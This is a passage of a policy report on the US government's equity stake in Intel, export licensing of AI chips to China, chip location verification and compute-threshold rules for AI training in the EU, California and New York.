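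The warrants are the only part of the deal meant to influence a specific business decision, whether Intel keeps control of its fabs. If Intel sold control, the government could buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each, at the other shareholders' expense. That right would have been worth about $1.2 billion when the two sides signed the deal and roughly $17.7 billion at the share price of $93.74 on October 27, 2026, so the penalty for selling the fabs has grown with Intel's stock price. But the warrants don't require Intel to build anything, and Intel could let its fabs fall behind TSMC's without triggering them.

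Commerce also gave up powers it had under the grant. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, Commerce dropped the project milestones, most workforce rules and a requirement that Intel share cash flow from projects that did unusually well. Intel still can't spend the grant money on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faces limits on expanding production in certain foreign countries, on joint research with certain foreign partners and on selling control of the company to them.

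This change weakened the government's leverage over Intel's Ohio fab. A month before the deal, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had announced that the company would slow construction there. Under the old contract, Commerce could have withheld money if the project fell too far behind, but it has now paid out the whole grant. Two months after the deal, the law professor James Fallows Tierney made a similar criticism in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* (2025), describing the deal as turning conditional grants into permanent capital "with no strings attached." That is slightly too strong, because some restrictions remain, but the conditions on what Intel had to build are gone.

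None of the terms concerns AI. Commerce can't use its shares to decide which AI developers get Intel's chips or what they train on them. The stake could still affect the amount of AI development if it helps Intel become a serious alternative to TSMC, since fabs are among the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain. That would take years, and it would increase the computing power available to everyone who can pay for it.

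### How Intel came to agree

On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Tan resign, posting that he was "highly CONFLICTED," as Axios' *Trump demands Intel CEO resign, alleging conflicts over China ties* (2025) reported. Four days later Tan met Trump at the White House. Trump later said that at that meeting he had proposed that Intel give the United States 10 percent of the company, and that Tan had agreed to consider it. The board met on August 14 and 20, then approved the agreement at a third meeting on August 22.

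Documents from Paisner's lawsuit describe a call that month between Intel's chief financial officer and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. According to Intel's notes, Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary for the directors, he accepted that the board could refuse but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), citing reporting by WIRED, adds that the board's minutes called the economic terms unattractive in their current form. Two days later the directors approved the deal.

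The notes are only Intel's record of what Shapiro said, and the full notes of the board meetings remain sealed at Intel's request (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). Intel's record is still fairly convincing because it weakens the company's argument in court that its board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Both accounts could be true if Commerce was willing to discuss when it would pay but not whether it would get a tenth of the company.

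Paisner filed a derivative suit in Delaware in March 2026, asking the court to cancel the government's shares. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors will not. Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported. Intel and Commerce filed separate motions to dismiss on May 21, according to the court docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Judge Richard Andrews is due to hear the case on December 10.

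Paisner claims that Intel got nothing of value, since the government owed it the money anyway. Trump helped this argument by boasting that he had paid "ZERO" for the shares. But Intel immediately received money that it would otherwise have earned over several years, and it no longer had to meet deadlines that it might have missed. A court could find this a poor exchange for 433 million shares and still accept that the directors were entitled to make it.

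His other main claim, that no law lets Commerce acquire stock in a company like Intel, is harder to answer. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees. When Congress wanted a federal agency to buy minority stakes, as with the US International Development Finance Corporation in 2018, it expressly allowed this. The government's best reply is probably that the Act also gives the commerce secretary broad authority to enter into agreements and "other transactions" on terms he considers appropriate. Intel told investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable."

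The judge may never reach that question, because he could rule that Paisner should first have asked the board to sue. Anyone else would then have difficulty raising it. Paisner can get into court because he owns Intel stock, but federal courts have held since the 1920s that people generally can't sue over government spending just because they pay taxes.

### Influence without votes

Commerce has promised not to oppose Intel's board, but Intel still considers what the department wants. In August 2026, while preparing to sell $15 billion of new stock, Tan first called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026). Lutnick approved, although the government did not buy any of the new shares and the sale reduced its percentage of the company. The published terms did not require Tan to ask. Intel also hired one of Trump's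 economic advisers to run its government affairs unit, Calcalist reported.

Intel can also benefit from its relationship with the government. Shapiro had advised Intel's board to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration," including help with customers. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple had agreed to buy chips from Intel, and Intel's stock rose (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). Apple had its own business reasons to want a supplier besides TSMC, so the announcement does not prove that anyone pressured it. But the president can affect Apple's costs through tariffs, and the government, as an owner of Intel stock, gains when a large company becomes Intel's customer.

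The shares themselves probably don't give the government much of this influence. Trump demanded Tan's resignation, and Shapiro gave his warning, before the government owned any Intel stock. They could do so because the administration controlled the grants and regulated much of Intel's business. Intel would still have good reason to listen to the commerce secretary if the department sold all its shares.

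The shares create a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips and subsidizes Intel's competitors, and it now has money at stake in how those competitors do. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the legal liability of company directors, points out that the conflict also affects Intel's board. Directors may accept a bad deal to keep a regulator happy, then defend it as necessary to secure public funding.

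The government's stake may also make it harder for Intel to defend itself against patent claims. Intel often asks the US patent office to cancel patents that other companies accuse it of infringing. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that federal agencies can't use this procedure, and the patent office has since applied similar reasoning to a company with ties to the Chinese state. Bloomberg Government's *Intel’s Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* reports that Intel's opponents could now make the same argument against it. The patent office's director has said that the percentage of government ownership does not necessarily settle the question, which leaves him free to decide either way. His office is part of the Commerce Department, so the government, Intel's largest shareholder, would be deciding whether it controls Intel.

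### Other companies and Nvidia

The Intel deal was part of a larger program that had already begun. When the plan for Intel became public, Fortune (2025) compared it with the Pentagon's recent $400 million purchase of stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. By December 1, 2026, the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. No agency publishes an official list. Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes pending deals and unused warrants but leaves out the investments that Congress authorized in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations includes those investments, and in July it counted 37 deals totaling $27.6 billion (Hillman, 2026, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*), about a third of which was the $8.9 billion for Intel.

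Several of the newer stakes also involve chips or electricity. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries, which makes chips with older technology, agreed to give Commerce about 4 percent of its stock under a plan in which Japan will finance two new plants in New York. Its chief executive said this would raise the government's holding to about 7 percent. Later that month Commerce signed preliminary agreements for $389 million in CHIPS Act research awards, most of it for two companies that want to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. According to *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026), the department will take a "non-voting" stake in each case.

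The administration had already shown that it could obtain control over a company's decisions. In 2025 it let the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel in return for a "golden share," which has no ordinary financial value but lets the government veto certain business decisions. A golden share in Intel could have included a veto over closing a fab or canceling the one in Ohio.

Trump has also talked about the government taking a stake in Nvidia. He told the New York Post on November 24 that he had thought about it and that it was "probably not too late," but by early December he had not raised the idea with the company (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). Primack writes that senior White House officials want the remarks taken seriously. He expects members of both parties in Congress to examine any such deal closely.

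The government could not acquire a stake in Nvidia the way it did in Intel, because Nvidia has no large federal grants to convert into shares. Nvidia was worth $4.3 trillion in August 2025 (Fortune, 2025). At that price, a 10% stake would cost $430 billion, about eight times the whole CHIPS Act. Congress would be very unlikely to approve such a purchase, so the administration would have to offer something other than money, most likely favorable regulation and above all permission to export. The government already has an arrangement to take a share of Nvidia's chip sales to China, and it would also profit as a part owner from each export license it granted. This conflict of interest would be far more serious than at Intel, because many of the world's leading AI models are trained on Nvidia's chips.

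### The case for sharing the gains

The administration's main defense of the Intel deal is that taxpayers should benefit when they finance a company's recovery. "We think America should get the benefit of the bargain," Lutnick said that August. The idea also has support on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders quickly backed the Intel stake, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*.

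The government's stake has done very well financially so far. Ehsan calculates that the shares were worth $40.6 billion on October 27, more than four times the grants that paid for them. That figure is probably out of date. The Straits Times' *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (2026) reports on a separate lawsuit, filed in November, over a one-day fall in Intel's stock. A 29% fall from the October price would leave the stake worth about $29 billion, still more than three times the grants. The old contract's cash-flow clause would also have given taxpayers part of the gains, but only from projects that beat their targets.

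Critics can fairly answer that one success proves little about 41 investments, and that part of the gain came from Intel's other owners, who include many Americans' pension funds. The public benefit also depends on what the government does with the gain. Divided equally, $29 billion would be a little over $200 per American household, but the deal pays households nothing. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett has compared the stakes to a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund, a state investment fund like Norway's. Without a law creating such a fund, a later administration could sell the shares, and the public might barely notice.

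### How voters could affect the stake

Americans can influence the Intel stake mainly by electing a president, who appoints the commerce secretary. Congress passed the grants but never voted on turning them into stock. Nobody held a public hearing before the deal, and Intel's board considered it for about a week. A September 2025 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), criticized the deal for having no conditions to ensure that workers and taxpayers benefited, but he was free to ignore it. The public therefore has little control over the government's stake, and even the government's formal control over Intel is weak.

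The public can read the main terms of the Intel agreement, but not OpenAI's electricity contract in Georgia. The Intel terms are public because US law requires publicly traded companies to report such deals. Many of the government's newer stakes are in private companies, which don't have this duty, and even at Intel the conditions of the Secure Enclave award remain confidential.

Some Democrats want to use the stakes rather than sell them. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how the holdings could serve their goals after the 2028 election. A new president would inherit the promise to vote with Intel's board, but Congress could probably release the government from it. The agreement lets the Commerce Department change the terms on its own to comply with new federal laws, and never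 requires it to vote unlawfully. Congress could therefore order the department to vote its shares independently, or to support proposals on where Intel builds fabs and whom it supplies. Intel might challenge such a law in court, and 9 percent of the votes would rarely decide a shareholder vote alone. The government would have a much stronger position with a holding closer to the one Sanders has since proposed for AI companies, half of the stock with full voting rights.

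## Export licenses for AI chips

The Commerce Department decides which foreign customers may buy advanced AI chips, including most of those made in fabs outside the United States. This gives it much more influence over AI than its shares in Intel do. Exporters need a license from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell these chips to China and a changing list of other countries. The licenses affect where much of the world's AI computing power goes, but the public has less influence over them than Georgians have over a gas plant.

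### How a license works

An exporter first compares the chip with the government's performance limits. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send China a data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. They also need one for some slower chips, such as those with very fast memory.

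The exporter applies to BIS for a license and names the buyer, the final user and the purpose. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review the application, and a disagreement among them can go to the president. Officials usually start from a default, except in case-by-case review. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse it. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade them to make an exception. BIS can open or close a market by changing the default, without any new law.

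In January 2026, BIS replaced a presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2026). The TPP figures below are based on the manufacturers' published speeds, except those for Blackwell, which are based on Epoch AI's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Policy for exports to China |
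|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | about 40,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X fits so neatly under both limits that officials probably drew them around it. To qualify for the easier review, an exporter must also certify several things:

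- Sales to China will not delay any American order or take up fab capacity that American customers need.
- China will receive no more than half as many of these chips as American customers have.
- The buyer will screen its own users and keep out prohibited ones.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could buy 500,000. That would be nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. None of the conditions concerns the safety of the models a buyer trains.

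### Foreign goods made with American technology

Nvidia's most advanced chips come mainly from TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. American law still applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American license for a product made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant that depends on them. Nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, so the rule covers AI chips from almost any company. A fab that ignored it could lose the spare parts and software it needs to operate.

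BIS has extended this approach several times, including to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign product is usually exempt from American controls if only a small part of its value is American. That exemption does not apply to AI chips if somebody knows they will end up in a prohibited data center, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

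The rule depends on fabs knowing their customers. In 2024 TSMC discovered that a chip it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, matched one inside an AI processor from Huawei, which was under American sanctions. BIS responded by requiring fabs to presume that an advanced chip is meant for a data center unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 it gave fabs fewer ways to show that a chip is meant for something else when its designer is in a country subject to the license requirement.

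### Dutch licenses for ASML's machines

China could do without foreign chips if it could make enough of its own, so the United States also wants to keep chipmaking machines out of China. It can't do this alone, because the Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's EUV machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019.

ASML also sells an older kind of machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. It can make fairly advanced chips, but with more steps and more waste. The Netherlands began requiring export licenses for the best of these machines in September 2023. A month later, the United States imposed its own controls on two slightly older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over licensing both models in September 2024.

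The United States could try to control all such machines through the foreign direct product rule, but when it extended the rule in 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own. Forcing them to comply would be risky, because Dutch and Japanese officials do the inspections and companies can redesign their machines to avoid American parts. American toolmakers also want Japan to join any ban, since Japanese competitors could otherwise take over their sales in China. The Netherlands has much to lose by agreeing, because ASML made about 36 percent of its 2024 sales in China.

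Congress may nevertheless increase the pressure. The MATCH Act, part of a defense bill released on December 8, 2026, would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that lawmakers had softened the original version. The current version would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies can now export to China. Dutch voters can influence their government's licenses through parliament, but such a law would leave their government less to decide.

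### From the first limits to the diffusion rule

The first broad controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and legally sold the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. An H800 could calculate as fast as an H100, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. BIS stopped using connection speed as a criterion in October 2023. At the same time, it extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes.

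In its last week, the Biden administration tried to turn these rules into a worldwide system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, let companies in about 18 allied countries import chips fairly freely, continued to block China's access, and capped what most other countries could buy. It also required licenses to export the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and several governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

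That announcement may have opened a gap in the controls. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia might have bought Blackwell chips without licenses through their subsidiaries there. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that companies headquartered in China still needed licenses wherever they operated, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. It was unclear how many chips had been shipped in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and the guidance didn't require data centers to stop using them.

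### Sales to China for a share of the revenue

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it needed a license to export the chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump in July, and within days the administration agreed to grant licenses. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

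Such payments are legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control law forbids fees for license applications. In January 2026 the administration therefore put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The new review policy covers only chips shipped from the United States after testing there, so an H200 from Taiwan has to enter the country and incur the tariff before it can go to China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* simply calls this a 25 percent fee from the exporters.

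The payment does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. Supporters of the sales argue instead that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's older chips will stay dependent on its software while Americans have the better hardware. Whether or not they are right, the payment gives the government a reason to approve sales that is unrelated to security, because the government would earn $250 million on every $1 billion of chips.

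### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy a Blackwell chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia. BIS restricted this with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for anyone who supplies AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A data center that starts serving such customers later also needs a license. Data centers that were already serving them when the rule took effect have until February 17, 2027, to get one.

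"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, either in one data center or across several that work as a unit. About 300 Blackwell GPUs reach that limit, and they use less than a megawatt. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly half the figure Heim and colleagues give for GPT-4. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have totaled nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites, but it would have trouble training one large model that way.

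The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. This spares companies like ByteDance some disruption, but the same chips can train a language model at other times, and an inspector outside the building couldn't tell which they were being used for.

BIS also added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Amazon can therefore bring chips into Johor more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

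The legal basis for controlling rentals is less secure than for controlling shipments. Export law covers goods and technology that move, while a customer in Shenzhen who rents a chip in Johor only sends data back and forth. BIS therefore regulates whoever ships or transfers the chip. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable." In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The defense bill would require a license rule for remote access, so later administrations couldn't simply drop it.

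### Effects on Chinese computing power

Some chips reach China illegally, often through companies in Southeast Asia that claim to be the final users. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would provide about an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. In an American case made public in December 2025, prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

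China still has far less computing power than the United States. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset and China 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons to hide what they have, so the real gap may be smaller. American companies also had more money to spend and would probably have led even without export controls.

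Statements by Chinese developers suggest that the controls limit them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In 2025 DeepSeek attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to a smaller training run. Alibaba's Justin Lin complained in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

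Developers may blame a chip shortage for failures that have other causes. But a company like DeepSeek also has reason to tell investors and customers that it can manage without American chips, which makes it more believable when it admits to a shortage. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 with a model built on V3, a model it had trained on chips that Nvidia sold legally.

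### Effects on China's chip industry

Opponents of the controls argue that they create the competitor they are meant to hold back. Chinese developers who can't rely on Nvidia buy from Huawei, which can use the revenue to improve its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but it is hard to dispute that the share fell. China's makers of chipmaking equipment have also grown quickly. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

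However, China's production of AI chips has remained small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Some industry analysts put the figure several times higher, partly because Huawei still had a stock of parts made by TSMC. Even 800,000 chips as fast as H100s would have provided less than half the computing power that OpenAI alone had at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's estimate, and Huawei's chips were slower than H100s.

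China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, so the 2022 export controls can't have caused its whole effort to replace foreign chips. They probably made that effort more urgent, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished chips increases demand for Chinese ones, while a ban on chipmaking machines limits how many Chinese fabs can produce. If the United States blocks the chips while its allies keep selling the machines, Huawei benefits more than necessary. A strict ban on machines weakens the argument for selling H200s, because Chinese fabs couldn't fill the gap for years. The evidence so far supports the view that the controls delay China's AI industry by limiting its computing power. The length of the delay depends mostly on whether the Netherlands and Japan restrict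 sales of the machines.

### Who decides

US agencies normally have to publish a draft of a regulation, take public comments and explain their final choice. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from both the comment process and this kind of court review. BIS cited this law when it opened the Chinese market to the H200 overnight. A company that loses a license can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but generally not that they made a poor decision.

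This exemption is partly justified. If BIS announced a ban 60 days in advance, Chinese companies would use that time to stockpile chips. That reason does not apply when BIS loosens controls, as it did for the H200, because companies cannot stockpile chips they are not yet allowed to buy. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect, but it can ignore them.

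BIS doesn't always decide the rules it issues. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury has led trade talks with China, so its involvement suggests that chip licenses have become part of a wider negotiation. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on this when he met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

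Because so few people make the decisions, access to those people is valuable. Huang met with Trump only a few days before the reversal on the H20. In 2025 Nvidia also lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. Some AI developers lobby for tighter controls. Anthropic, for example, supports strict controls, which also weaken its Chinese competitors. Ordinary voters have no comparable access. They can elect a different president, but in 2024 Trump's voters could hardly have known whether they were choosing more chip exports to China or fewer.

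### Congress and the 2026 defense bill

Both parties in Congress have tried to take back some of this power. The main proposal is the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose Senate sponsors include Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. A House committee approved its own version in January 2026, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

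The procedure comes from arms sales, where Congress has used it since 1976, as the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) points out. Brian Mast of Florida set out the details in an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House in June:

1. BIS decides that it wants to grant a license for a Chinese buyer.
2. It sends the application to one committee in each chamber, with the number of chips, the buyer's identity and a certification that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services.
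3. The committees have 30 days to examine it, or 60 in late summer.
4. BIS can't issue the license if Congress enacts a joint resolution against it in that time.

The last step, a joint resolution, is a weak check because it needs the president's signature, and a president whose officials want to grant the license would usually veto it. Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him. It has never blocked an arms sale in this way, although it came close in 2019, when Trump vetoed three resolutions on weapons for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The 30-day notice may matter more than the vote, since officials may not pursue a license that they expect the committees to criticize. But the notice goes to the committees, and export law generally keeps applications confidential, so the public would be sure to learn the buyer's name only if a member of Congress introduced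 a resolution.

A flat ban on certain chips doesn't have this weakness. Mast's version would have ended existing licenses and banned sales of any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The shorter ban in the defense bill would keep Blackwell chips out of China for 18 months, according to McGuire. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval the measures needed, approved them on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

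The measures gained support after the disclosure of a relationship between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. American officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a much better chance of passing as part of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) than they would alone. Including them in the bill also makes them hard for voters to judge, because it has more than 4,000 pages, with provisions on Chinese cars and aviation safety, and a member who votes for it can later disown almost any part. As of December 8, the House had not voted on the bill.

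### People in importing countries

About 600 million people live in the five countries that BIS added in November. They have no vote in choosing the American officials who decide how many AI chips their countries can import. Anyone in the world can comment on the rule, but a Malaysian who wants it changed mostly depends on the Malaysian government to negotiate.

Malaysia's government isn't in a strong position. BIS has warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions and stricter chip licenses. Malaysia could lose sales of other goods over data centers that many people in Johor did not ask for. Those who protested there in February over their water supply might welcome fewer data centers, though Washington would be limiting them for other reasons.

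China's government also objected, denouncing the measures in the defense bill in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It can respond with its own chip policy and trade restrictions, so it has more influence over American decisions than Malaysia does, whatever the Chinese public thinks.

### Checking where chips are

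BIS has few inspectors abroad, and a buyer can show them a warehouse of servers one week and sell the servers the next. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved 42–0, would require exporters to use a more reliable check. The original *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to put location verification on every covered chip. Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a milder version in June 2026, as another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). His version allows a year and accepts other methods, such as regular audits or a statement from an American company that it still controls the chips.

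The technical method in the bill relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a key that only it holds and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore gets the answer within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometers away. A chip in Johor would easily pass this test, but an answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

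A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, which makes a quick answer strong evidence. A slow answer proves much less, because internet traffic often takes detours. The method therefore needs landmarks near every large group of data centers. It has other limits:

- Someone who extracts the secret key can answer from a different machine in the permitted place.
- A chip without an internet connection doesn't answer at all. Officials learn that it is missing, but not where it went.
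- The check locates the chip and not its user, so it can't detect a Chinese company that rents computing power in Johor.

Location checks would help against smuggling, but because of the last limit they would do little to enforce the November rule. To enforce it, BIS has to rely on data centers to identify their customers and report honestly.

The checks would also reduce privacy. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user. That record would reveal which companies, universities and governments abroad are building AI, and how much, so spies and thieves would want it. It wouldn't track individuals directly, because these chips sit in data centers. The text calls for the department to be flexible where other countries' privacy laws conflict with the requirement, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

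Many foreign customers worry more about a remote kill switch. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which the company denied building. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any physical change to the chips, but it doesn't forbid the department to use its other powers to do so. Buyers in countries such as Brazil or Malaysia would have no vote on that decision.

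## Legal duties triggered by the size of a training run

Export licenses affect who gets AI chips, but they set no safety conditions for the models that buyers train. Other laws give developers duties, such as reporting accidents or testing for dangerous abilities, when the computation used in a training run exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York. None of the three requires permission before training, but some legislators and at least one AI company's chief executive now want governments to be able to stop a training run.

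### Estimating the size of a training run

A language model consists of numbers called parameters, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, for a total of two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. This count ignores some smaller calculations, but it is close for most large language models.

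Meta reports that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold with a model of that size.

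Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion tokens, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold.

The largest developers can now pass these thresholds quickly. At 40 percent of its rated speed, the one-gigawatt data center described earlier would reach 10²⁵ operations in about four hours and 10²⁶ in under two days.

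### The laws in Europe, California and New York

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The current rules all come from legislatures, and legislation is harder to undo than an executive order.

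| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general and a new state office |
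| Highest fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

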